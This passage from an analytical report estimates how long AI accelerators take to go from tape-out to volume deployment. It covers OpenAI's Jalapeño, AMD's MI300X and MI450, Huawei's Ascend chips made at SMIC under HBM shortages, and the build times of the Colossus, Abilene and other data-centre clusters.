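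Large numbers will take longer. In early December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI was negotiating to put about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre it would lease. Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026) adds that the developer was still trying to borrow billions of dollars to build it, and that one person familiar with the talks expected large-scale shipments only at the end of 2027. Jalapeño's rated power is 700 watts. If the site needs twice that for each chip, as Epoch AI's rule for whole data centres implies, 300 megawatts would support about 214,000 of them:

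300,000,000 watts ÷ (700 watts × 2) ≈ 214,000

This site alone would therefore bring Jalapeño deployment above 100,000 chips, but probably not before late 2027 or 2028. Other sites could reach that number first, since SB Energy's was not the only one under discussion.

Rubin reached customers sooner than Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño's progress "shockingly quick" next to Rubin's, which is fair for software. They date the tape-out of Rubin's full package design to October 2025, one month before Jalapeño's. Nvidia shipped Rubin racks for revenue ten months later, in August 2026, while Jalapeño had no announced deployment 13 months after its tape-out.

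The October date is later than the estimate of May to August 2025 given earlier for Rubin's tape-out. The two may refer to different events, because a company can finish designing a package after it finishes designing the dies. But the Rubin GPUs that Huang had in the lab on October 28 can't have come from a package design finished that month, so Nvidia must have used an earlier version. This somewhat supports the Fubon analysts who expected a second tape-out in the autumn, though Nvidia denied that it was redesigning the chip.

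Part of Jalapeño's wait may come from a respin. A second version, called B0, was in the factory in August 2026, with about 25% better performance per watt. OpenAI would hardly want to order the first version in large numbers with a better one so close. Chip makers usually change the letter in a version's name when they change the transistors, and the number when they change only the wiring. If OpenAI follows that custom, B0 had to start from blank wafers, which takes up to 25 weeks by the earlier calculation. The first finished B0 chips could therefore arrive as late as mid-February 2027.

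The other likely causes lie outside the chip. Tan told investors that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" AI chips than it was forecasting, but he wasn't sure customers could install them on time, because memory was in short supply and buildings were unfinished. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that OpenAI isn't selling the chip to others for now. That spares OpenAI one task that slows other makers, but it hasn't been enough to get its first-generation chip into volume deployment sooner than one of Nvidia's.

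### AMD, which sells to others

AMD is the best comparison for Nvidia because it also sells accelerators to outside customers. Its MI300X was ambitious, with 12 processor dies, some stacked on others, and eight stacks of HBM. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, held up a closely related chip, the MI300A, on stage in January 2023, so first silicon existed by then and tape-out was probably in mid-2022 or earlier. AMD planned to send customers samples of the MI300X in the third quarter of 2023 and launched it that December.

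AMD reported more than $400 million of data centre GPU revenue for the last quarter of 2023. The MI300 family therefore took about 15 months or more to go from tape-out to first substantial revenue, or perhaps 12 if AMD paid for priority lots. That is close to the H100's 10 to 15 months and Rubin's 11 to 16.

Output then grew about as fast as the H100's, at least at first. Su said at the end of April 2024 that the MI300 family had passed $1 billion in total sales, and it brought in more than $1 billion in the following quarter. Citi analysts estimated that Microsoft paid about $10,000 for each MI300X and other customers $15,000 or more. At those prices, 100,000 accelerators cost between $1 billion and $1.5 billion, so AMD shipped its 100,000th between about March and June 2024. This was roughly five to eight months after the ramp began, against four to eight for the H100. The estimate treats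 the MI300A, which AMD sold in large numbers for a US government supercomputer, as the same product.

Software held back the MI300X for longer than hardware did. SemiAnalysis spent months testing it and reported in December 2024, a year after the launch, that bugs in AMD's software made it very hard to train models on the chip without help from AMD's engineers. Microsoft and Meta had less trouble because they used it mostly for inference, on a few models that their own engineers could adapt, much as they would for an in-house chip.

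AMD's next generation is the MI450, with a rack called Helios that holds 72 accelerators, like Nvidia's NVL72, and is AMD's first product of this kind. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to install six gigawatts of AMD accelerators, starting with one gigawatt of MI450s in the second half of 2026. In February 2026, AMD told investors to expect the first revenue in the third quarter and much more in the fourth. That same month, SemiAnalysis predicted only samples and small volumes in 2026, with mass production and the first real work for customers in the second quarter of 2027. AMD replied that it was on schedule.

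The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a start, since both forecasts have some racks leaving the factory in 2026. AMD's fourth-quarter results, due in early 2027, should show which forecast was closer. There is some reason to favour the slower one, because Nvidia's first GB200 racks took about two quarters to go from first delivery to steady output, and AMD is also moving to a 2-nanometre process and HBM4 in the same product.

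### The chips that never shipped

Companies publish timelines for chips that worked. Reuters reported that Meta's first attempt at an inference chip did badly in a small test deployment, and that in 2022 the company dropped it and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. Meta has published no tape-out date for that chip. In January 2025, Intel decided not to sell its planned accelerator Falcon Shores and to use it only for internal testing. In August 2025, Tesla broke up its Dojo team, which had been working on a second generation of Dojo training chips. None of these projects reached volume deployment, so they have no lag to include in the record.

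Leaving out abandoned accelerators makes the typical lag look shorter. Suppose four companies tape out accelerators. Three reach volume after 12, 14 and 18 months, and the fourth abandons its chip. The median of the three published figures is 14 months. Counting the abandoned chip as taking longer than the others raises the median to 16 months.

Partial failures are even harder to see. Microsoft announced Maia 100 in 2023, but The Information reported in 2025 that it wasn't running any of the company's AI services. Shan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Meta's and Microsoft's chip programmes had yet to succeed despite years of work. Unless it refers only to large language models, this is too harsh on Meta, which uses many MTIA chips to choose posts and advertisements. Still, a company can launch a chip and install the first rack soon after first silicon, yet gain little computing power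 from it.

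## Huawei's Ascend accelerators and production at SMIC

TSMC made the dies for nearly all the accelerators described so far. It also made chips for Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend accelerators, until US sanctions forced it to stop in 2020, according to TrendForce. Huawei then turned to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, which can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. This is the closest case to a state making accelerators without the leading suppliers. SMIC took roughly three and a half to five years to get from its first known 7-nanometre chip to accelerators in large numbers. The range is wide because Huawei was also using dies it had obtained from TSMC through an intermediary.

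### Printing fine lines with older machines

SMIC prints its chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. One DUV exposure can print parallel lines no closer than about 76 to 80 nanometres, measured from one line to the next. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, give 32.5 nanometres for the tightest wiring in SMIC's newest process. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC gets there with quadruple patterning, which works roughly like this:

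1. The machine prints lines 130 nanometres apart.
2. The factory coats both sides of each line with a thin film and removes the original line. The film that remains forms lines 65 nanometres apart.
3. The factory does the same to the new lines, which leaves lines 32.5 nanometres apart.

Further exposures then cut the lines wherever a wire has to end.

All this adds weeks to a wafer's time in the factory. SMIC doesn't publish its mask counts, but its newest process has a density between those of 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes. Based on the earlier estimates for making such chips without EUV, its wafers probably spend three to five months in the factory before packaging.

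The extra steps also lower the yield, because each one can add a defect or be slightly misaligned with the layer below. If each step leaves 99.5% of the working dies intact, 67% of the dies still work after 80 steps and 58% after 110.

SMIC calls the successive versions of this process N+1, N+2 and N+3. The trade site 3DTested reports that SMIC reached N+3 with equipment it had bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools.

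### From a bitcoin miner to the Ascend 950

In July 2022 the teardown firm TechInsights identified a 7-nanometre-class SMIC chip inside a bitcoin-mining machine that had apparently been on sale since July 2021. SMIC had not announced the process. A mining chip is an easy first product because it is small and repeats one simple circuit many times. Phone processors are harder to make, and Huawei's Kirin 9000S came two years after the mining machine went on sale. EnkiAI's *SMIC's AI Chip Strategy 2026* treats the Kirin 9000S as the proof that SMIC's N+2 process worked.

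| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | The bitcoin-mining machine goes on sale |
| July 2022 | TechInsights identifies its chip |
| August 2023 | Huawei releases a phone with the Kirin 9000S; Baidu orders 1,600 Ascend 910Bs |
| July–September 2024 | SMIC begins to ramp output of Ascend dies |
| September 2024 | Customers have samples of the Ascend 910C |
| May 2025 | Planned start of mass shipments of the 910C |
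| November 2025 | Huawei releases a phone with the Kirin 9030, made on N+3 |
| January–March 2026 | The Ascend 950PR is in mass production |
| October–December 2026 | Scheduled launch of the Ascend 950DT |

The last step was much faster than the earlier ones. According to Epoch AI, SMIC makes the Ascend 950's processor dies on N+3, so accelerators followed the first known N+3 phone chip within about four months. N+3 builds on N+2, and SMIC had by then been making large Ascend dies for more than a year.

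Huawei was already mass-producing a data centre accelerator on SMIC's N+3 process in March 2026, when TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* argued that N+3 would not be viable for such chips. It argued that yields would be too low on chips that large. TechInsights may still be right that yields are low, since Huawei has no other supplier and can accept yields that would ruin a competitor of TSMC.

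### Three million dies from TSMC

In 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. The 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two. SemiAnalysis had calculated that the stock was enough for both 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

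TechInsights later opened a 910C and found TSMC dies, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. The teardown doesn't show what share of 910Cs contained TSMC dies, but shipment estimates show how large it could have been. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Cottier and Bye (2026) give cumulative sales through March 2026 in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. The table treats all the 2024 units as 910Bs and uses Epoch AI's assumption that 80% of packages work.

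| Period | 910Bs | 910Cs | Dies inside them | Dies used, with failed packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 (Patel and colleagues) | 659,000 | 653,000 | 1.97 million | 2.46 million |
| To March 2026 (Cottier and Bye) | 600,000 | 907,000 | 2.41 million | 3.02 million |

Huawei had enough TSMC dies to make every Ascend it shipped in 2024 and 2025, and nearly every one up to March 2026, without any dies from SMIC. Its shipments therefore can't be used to determine when SMIC reached volume production.

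SMIC was also making Ascend dies, probably in large numbers. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2.5 million in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They also expected Huawei to run out of TSMC dies by about June 2026. Both forecasts can be right if Huawei packaged the TSMC dies first and stored many of SMIC's.

The lag from SMIC's first 7-nanometre chip depends on which event counts as volume:

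| End point | Date | Lag from July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei ships its 100,000th 910B, whoever made the dies | March–June 2024 | just under 3 years |
| SMIC's output of Ascends reaches the hundreds of thousands | first half of 2025 | 3.5 to 4 years |
| Huawei ships its 100,000th 950PR | about spring 2026 | nearly 5 years |

The first row, based only on Huawei's shipments, makes SMIC look at least half a year faster than it was. The second row is the best estimate, but it relies on SemiAnalysis figures that 3DTested reports with some scepticism. The third row is the safest, because Huawei designed the 950 after losing access to TSMC's wafers. Counting from July 2022, when the process became public, would make each lag a year too short.

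These lags don't measure how fast SMIC could have increased Ascend production, because Huawei had less reason to hurry while it had dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues also note that SMIC used only a small part of its advanced capacity for Ascend dies, because small phone processors were more profitable at its yields. If SMIC had used all of the 45,000 advanced wafers a month that they estimate for the end of 2025, it could have made about 17 million Ascend dies a year, at 80 dies per wafer and a 40% yield.

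### From samples to the 100,000th accelerator

Each Ascend accelerator took much less time to reach volume deployment than the manufacturing process did. Huawei doesn't report revenue by accelerator, so this section dates volume deployment from the 100,000th unit instead of from the point where an accelerator reaches a tenth of revenue.

Reuters reported that Baidu, the Chinese search company, ordered 1,600 Ascend 910B chips in August 2023 and had received about 1,000 by October. Huawei made 200,000 910B chips in 2024, according to a Financial Times report that TrendForce relayed, while Patel and colleagues put the figure at up to about 500,000. If production was even over the year, Huawei made the 100,000th chip of 2024 between March and June.

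For the 910C, the higher estimate of 653,000 in 2025 puts the 100,000th chip around June, since mass shipments were due to start in May. The Financial Times reported a plan for only 100,000 that year, which would put the 100,000th in December. The last column adds the four months that Cottier and Bye allow between the sale of an Ascend and its first use.

| Accelerator | First known samples or deliveries | 100,000th unit | Lag | 100,000 running |
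|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | August–October 2023 | March–June 2024 | 5 to 10 months | July–October 2024 |
| 910C | September 2024 | June–December 2025 | 9 to 15 months | October 2025–April 2026 |
| 950PR | no public date | about spring 2026 | unknown | about autumn 2026 |

The date for the 950PR assumes that Huawei's reported plan for 750,000 in 2026 is roughly on schedule.

Blackwell took four to nine months to go from samples to its first volume quarter, so the 910B was about as fast and the 910C was slower. Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies distorts these lags too, because it had enough for hundreds of thousands of 910Cs before mass production began, and those units needed only packaging, memory and testing.

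### The reported yields

SMIC and Huawei don't publish yields. The public figures come from unnamed people and from a bank's forecast:

| Reported | Chips | Yield | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Ascend 910B | 50% | Reuters' sources |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910C | 20% | Reuters' sources |
| February 2025 | Ascend 910C | close to 40% | two people who spoke to the Financial Times |
| 2025 | SMIC's AI chips, by the end of the year | 30% | Morgan Stanley forecast |
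| Late 2025 | Cambricon's AI chips | about 20% | press report |

Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) takes the first two figures from Reuters. They seem hard to reconcile, because the 910C consists of two dies of the kind used in the 910B. The 20% may refer to finished accelerators rather than individual dies. If half of all dies worked and a plant joined them in pairs without testing them first, only a quarter of the pairs would have two good dies, and packaging faults would reduce that share further. Plants normally test dies first to avoid this loss, so this explanation is speculative.

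According to Financial Times sources quoted by Wccftech, the yield had doubled in a year from 20% to 40%, and Huawei was aiming for 60%. The newspaper also reported that Huawei had made no 910Cs in 2024, so the 20% figure must describe trial wafers or another chip.

Later figures don't confirm that the yield kept rising. Morgan Stanley's forecast is below the level the Financial Times had already reported, but Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* bases its account of the forecast only on a snippet from social media. Tom's Hardware gives a figure for Cambricon, another Chinese designer that uses SMIC, but it is for a different chip. The only evidence for the Ascend 950 is TechInsights' warning about N+3. A yield of 20 to 40% for the 910C is a fair reading of this evidence, but there is little evidence of where in that range SMIC was at any given time.

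### What a change from 20% to 40% does

Each die in the 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, and roughly 80 fit on a wafer. With 1,000 wafers a month, and ignoring failed packages:

| | 20% yield | 40% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies per month | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| 910Cs per month | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Months of output for 100,000 910Cs | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Wafers for 100,000 910Cs | 12,500 | 6,250 |

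The silicon cost of each accelerator also halves. This is consistent with *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* (Tsai and Li), which reports that the Ascend line first made money at this yield. As in the earlier output model, output doubles only if Huawei has enough packaging and memory for the extra dies.

Huawei gained even more by changing the design. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and thinks Huawei shrank them to improve the yield. By the simple yield formula used for the H100, a defect rate that leaves 20% of the larger dies working leaves 38% of the smaller ones. About 143 of them fit on a wafer, so:

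910C: 80 × 0.20 ÷ 2 = 8 accelerators per wafer

950: 143 × 0.38 ÷ 2 = 27 accelerators per wafer

That is more than three times as many chips from the same wafer, with no improvement in the factory. The true gain is probably smaller because N+3 is newer than N+2 and likely has more defects. Each 950 also does less arithmetic than a 910C. It does about half as much as an H100, while a 910C does about three-quarters as much.

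### When memory became the limit

Until 2025 Huawei had more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than it could use. On December 2, 2024, the US government announced controls on HBM sales to China, with full compliance required by December 31. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China that month. Chinese firms acquired about 13 million stacks in total from all suppliers, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

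Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Huawei could easily have made more than 805,000 Ascends that year if it had had more HBM, and expected China to run out of foreign stacks by the end of the year. Epoch AI has the stock lasting into 2026:

Huawei's share: 80% of 13 million = 10.4 million stacks

used in late 2024 and 2025: (300,000 910Bs × 4 + 610,000 910Cs × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

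left for 2026: 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 910Cs

The 0.8 is again the package yield. Smuggled memory would raise the number of 910Cs to 430,000. On either account, memory replaced dies as the limit on production during 2025 and became much scarcer in 2026.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity support this, even though they differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues give 45,000 wafers a month, while TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report of fewer than 20,000 for all of China, presumably also per month. Even 20,000 wafers with a 20% yield would make 160,000 910Cs a month if SMIC used them for nothing else, and Huawei had memory for only a small part of that.

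China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was only starting to produce HBM. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and estimated that Huawei could make more than five million if memory supply were not a limit.

Huawei responded by selling the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the kind found in phones and laptops, which CXMT already made in quantity. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the HBM in the 950DT. Huawei recommends the 950PR for the stage in which a model reads a user's request, because that stage depends less on memory speed. The 950DT was due about nine months after the 950PR, and Epoch AI links the gap to CXMT's slow start in HBM. If this is right, memory supply delayed a product whose dies were already in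 mass production.

Additional HBM capacity also takes months to increase accelerator output. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished accelerator, so wafers that CXMT started after July 2026 add nothing to that year's output.

### High and low estimates of output

Forecasts of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four or more in both years:

| Year | Estimate | Origin | Main assumption |
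|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 200,000 Ascends or fewer | US Commerce Department official, June 2025 | method not public |
| 2025 | 400,000 (100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs) | Huawei's plan, in the Financial Times | yield close to 40% |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI | stockpiled foreign dies and memory |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues | stockpiled foreign dies and memory |
| 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Chinese-made HBM only |
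| 2026 | about 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends | Huawei's plan, in Bloomberg | method not public |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI | several sources of memory, including smuggling |

The higher estimates for 2025 are better supported because they account for the foreign dies and memory that teardowns have found in the 910C. They agree closely, but they are not fully independent, since Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis. According to Particle.news, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, double the previous year's output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which is between the lower and higher estimates.

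Most of the difference between Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 and that of Patel and colleagues comes from memory that Patel and colleagues left out. Epoch AI's 1.5 million accelerators consist of 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM and 750,000 950PRs with other memory. The forecasts are close on Chinese-made HBM, which supports 240,000 accelerators in Epoch AI's and 250,000 to 300,000 in Patel and colleagues'. Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for running the leading models on a large scale, and so underestimated Huawei's willingness to design an accelerator around it.

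The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. That makes Epoch AI's total more plausible, though a company's own forecast is likely to be optimistic. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, but only 80,000 of the 2026 units depend on memory smuggled that year. Epoch AI's total would match the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of its estimate for Nvidia.

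### Ascends at work in Horinger

The best public evidence that Ascend chips are in use, and not only shipped, comes from Huawei's data centre campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimate that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were running there by November 2026.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to estimate that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment, based on the type, size and number of cooling units on their roofs. Three of the four showed signs of use, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or the coloured blur that a moving fan leaves in an image. The report multiplies the capacity of those three by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area, which gives 170 megawatts. It then assumes that each building holds the mix of accelerators that Huawei was selling four months before the building opened.

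| Building observed to be operating | Date | Cumulative computing power, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First | June 11, 2025 | 19,000 |
| Second | May 12, 2026 | 41,000 |
| Third | August 18, 2026 | 81,000 |

Nobody has counted the accelerators at Horinger, and the estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, which corresponds to about 50,000 to 200,000 Ascends. Horinger alone could therefore hold more or fewer than 100,000 Ascends. The estimate takes its accelerator types from sales data, so it can't independently confirm those data. It does show that Huawei was using power and cooling on a scale that would make little sense without a large supply of accelerators.

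A second site adds to the evidence that the 910C has reached volume deployment. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts the computing power of another campus in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, all from 910Cs. If each 910C equals 0.76 H100s, Cottier and Bye's figure, the campus has about 162,000 of them, and the two sites together would hold more than 260,000.

### The Ascend 950 in service

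TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend accelerators. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that the software was already handling large-scale user traffic on the 950DT. For requests averaging about 98,000 tokens (pieces of text), the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens a second.

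Those operating figures come from a paid service, so they are better evidence of useful work than a launch date or a benchmark. They also show progress with Huawei's software. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascends but couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers on hand, according to Epoch AI, and went back to Nvidia. But serving a finished model is easier than training one, and DeepSeek's statement doesn't show that the 950DT can do both.

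DeepSeek didn't disclose how many 950DTs it was using. Huawei had scheduled the accelerator for the fourth quarter, so DeepSeek either had it in service within two months of launch or received units early. Either is faster than the four months that Cottier and Bye assume, as expected for a favoured customer's first machines.

Larger numbers depend on Huawei's output. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a plan to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre still under construction in September. That is at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If Huawei makes most of these chips in the fourth quarter and ordinary customers need four months to install them, the 950DT will reach volume deployment in early 2027.

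## From delivered accelerators to a running cluster: Colossus and other fast builds

Estimates of the last interval, from shipment to a running cluster, vary widely. Cottier and Bye allow four months in China, Epoch AI assumes three when it compares worldwide sales with the capacity of known data centres, and the largest cloud companies reportedly needed about one month for their first Rubin racks. The best-known figure is 19 days, which is how long Elon Musk's company xAI took to begin training a model at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, after the first rack arrived. But most of the site's accelerators began running later, and it took two and a half to three and a half months to get all 100,000 running.

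### From the loading dock to a long training run

Racks arrive with the accelerators already mounted in servers. Each rack at Colossus holds 64 H100s, according to Lockwood, so 100,000 H100s fill about 1,560 racks. Workers roll each rack into place, connect it to power and coolant, and check for leaks. Then they cable the network. Every accelerator needs its own link to the first of Colossus's three layers of Ethernet switches, so there are at least 100,000 links, not counting those between switches.

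Next, technicians run test programs and replace whatever fails. Newer racks make this harder. Lockwood (2026) writes in *GTC 2026 recap* that loading a tray too hastily into a GB200 rack can bend a pin, which takes the whole rack out of service for repair. Meanwhile, software engineers run small training jobs, find what slows them down, and move to larger ones.

A long training run is the hardest test, because all the accelerators work on one calculation and a single failure can stop it. Meta has published failure figures from two early large runs. When it trained its OPT-175B model on 992 of Nvidia's A100s, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. Engineers took servers out of the run more than 100 times, although it needed only 124 at once. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, with 419 unexpected interruptions,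 about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults:

16,384 accelerators: 54 × 24 hours ÷ 419 = one interruption every 3.1 hours

100,000 accelerators at the same rate: one every 30 minutes

Meta still spent more than 90% of those 54 days on useful training, because its software restarted most jobs automatically from saved copies. A company without such software would lose far more time. These failure rates are averages over many weeks, and new hardware tends to fail more often at first. None of the companies compared below has published failure rates for a cluster's first weeks.

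### The three clocks at Colossus

| Claim | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| 122 days for 100,000 H100s | start of the project, about May 3, 2024 | Musk says the cluster is online, September 2, 2024 |
| 19 days to first training | first rack rolls onto the floor | training begins, on an undisclosed number of accelerators |
| 92 days to double the site | not stated, probably November 2024 | 200,000 accelerators, February 2025 |

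The first clock is the easiest to check. Fortune (2024) quotes Musk's post that the project took 122 days "from start to finish", and counting back from September 2 gives a start date of May 3. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible construction, a new road on the site, to April 24, so May 3 is about right but may be nine days late. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, repeated the figure in its *S-1/A*, the filing for its share sale. This is stronger evidence than a social media post because a company can be sued for misleading investors. But SpaceX wrote only that it "brought online" the cluster in 122 days, without defining when the period began or ended.

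Nvidia (2024), which supplied the accelerators and the network, reported that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Training began in July 2024, according to Khan's *Elon’s ‘Colossus’ Supercomputer Built With 100K H100 NVIDIA GPUs Goes Online*, so the first rack arrived between mid-June and mid-July. A company can start training on the first few rows of racks while the rest are still being delivered, so the figure doesn't mean the whole cluster was ready in 19 days. Many accounts overstate it, including Tom's Hardware, which wrote that xAI's engineers had set up the whole supercomputer in that time.

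The 92 days xAI reports for doubling Colossus are the hardest to confirm. On its promotional page *Our gigafactory of compute*, xAI says it built Colossus in 122 days and then doubled it in 92, which suggests 214 days in total. The same page gives 276 days from groundbreaking to full scale, so about two months are unaccounted for. If the 92 days had started on September 2, xAI would have had 200,000 accelerators by December 3. But Fortune (2025) still put the site at 100,000 in early January, and Epoch AI dates the 200,000 to February 17, when xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000.

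Counting back 92 days from February gives a start in November. Nvidia said on October 28 that the doubling was already under way, so the 92 days don't cover all of the work. The two cluster sizes were announced 168 days apart.

### How many accelerators were running on September 2

Outside evidence suggests that fewer than 100,000 H100s were working at Colossus on September 2, although Musk's post gave the impression that all of them were. Epoch AI estimates that about 25,000 were running on August 11. In early September, two people with direct knowledge of xAI's chip order and the site's power supply told The Information that they believed fewer than half of the 100,000 were running. They mostly blamed shortages of power or networking equipment.

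Semafor reported in late September that xAI had run all 100,000 chips simultaneously for the first time that week. Its sources were also anonymous, but they put the milestone about three weeks after Musk's announcement even though their account was favourable to xAI. If the number of chips running grew steadily from 25,000 on August 11 to 100,000 around September 25, it would have been about 62,000 on September 2. Combined with The Information's report, that suggests 25,000 to 60,000 were running on September 2. Epoch AI lists 100,000 for that day, but it seems to have taken the date from xAI.

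The first phase of Colossus therefore took about 145 days from Musk's starting date to 100,000 running accelerators. That is still extremely fast. The Information later reported that employees of a competing data centre company had flown over the building in a small plane to photograph it and work out what xAI had done.

### What xAI had ready beforehand

xAI started with a building. Colossus occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory, so xAI had a roof, walls, floors and road access from the start. In its filing, SpaceX compares the 122 days with about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on empty land. Much of that difference comes from the factory and would not recur at a site without one.

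The local grid could not meet the site's full power needs at first, so xAI used generators. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, says mobile generators arrived in June 2024, around the time of the first racks. Air-cooled chillers outside the factory provided cooling. Epoch AI's images show that xAI had removed or disconnected all the chillers by February 2026, after building permanent cooling towers. xAI evidently started with equipment it could get quickly and replaced it later.

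The accelerators were also available. Nvidia had been shipping H100s for well over a year, and by mid-2024 it was selling an estimated 100,000 H100s and H200s every two weeks. Server makers and engineers knew the H100 well, and Meta had already trained large models on it. Colossus is therefore good evidence of how quickly a company can install a mature accelerator in an existing building, but it has little bearing on how long a new one takes to become reliable.

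### Colossus 2 and its later starting line

xAI began a second, larger site in Memphis in early 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, date its start to March 7, when xAI bought a warehouse, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has workers clearing land beside the building on February 28. SpaceX told investors that it brought the first cluster there online, with about 110,000 GB200 accelerators, "even faster in 91 days".

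This comparison depends on a later starting point. On September 8, Epoch AI's images showed gas turbines that were not yet fully connected. By October 19 the power equipment looked finished, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster to about then, partly based on posts by Musk. October 19 is 233 days after the land clearing. Counting back 91 days from it gives July 20, more than four months after xAI bought the warehouse. Measured from the first site work, the original Colossus was faster, taking about five months compared with nearly eight.

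SpaceX says the second cluster, of 110,000 GB300s, took 64 days. Epoch AI dates it to about April 6, and in mid-January 2026 still counted only the first cluster. If those 64 days had started when the first cluster came online, the second would have been ready just before Christmas. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had added at least another 220,000 by June 15. It thinks its dates for the largest site at any given time have an 80% chance of being within three months of the actual date, and it allows six months for other entries.

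Musk also announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. According to 3DTested, satellite images showed only enough cooling for about 350 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing equipment didn't approach a gigawatt until June, so this announcement seems to have been about five months early, compared with three weeks early for the original Colossus.

### Abilene, Project Rainier and Prometheus

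Three other large sites have dated stages.

OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, part of its Stargate programme, consists of eight new buildings with about 50,000 accelerators each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives these dates:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Land clearing for the first two buildings | May 31, 2024 |
| First GB200 racks arrive | June 2025 |
| Building 1 fully running | about September 26, 2025 |
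| Building 2 fully running | about December 24, 2025 |
| Buildings 3 and 4 running | about May 23, 2026 |
| Buildings 5 and 6 delivered to OpenAI | by September 10, 2026 |
| Buildings 7 and 8 running | about November 1, 2026 (projection) |

On September 30, 2025, the developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase was live. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts 12 months from the start of construction above ground to that announcement, and calls this the fastest timeline Cleanview had measured. Building 1 took 16 months counting from land clearing. The first phase also includes Building 2, but trucks and construction equipment were still around that building in late September.

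Abilene also shows that the outside of a building is a poor guide to when its cluster starts running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished on March 24, 2026. Epoch AI's *Changelog* says the organization had expected 600 megawatts of capacity to be running by April 1. But Oracle, which owns the accelerators, wrote on April 22 that 200 megawatts were operational, only enough for two buildings. Epoch AI then moved its estimate to late May. Fitting out and testing a building that looks complete can evidently take two months.

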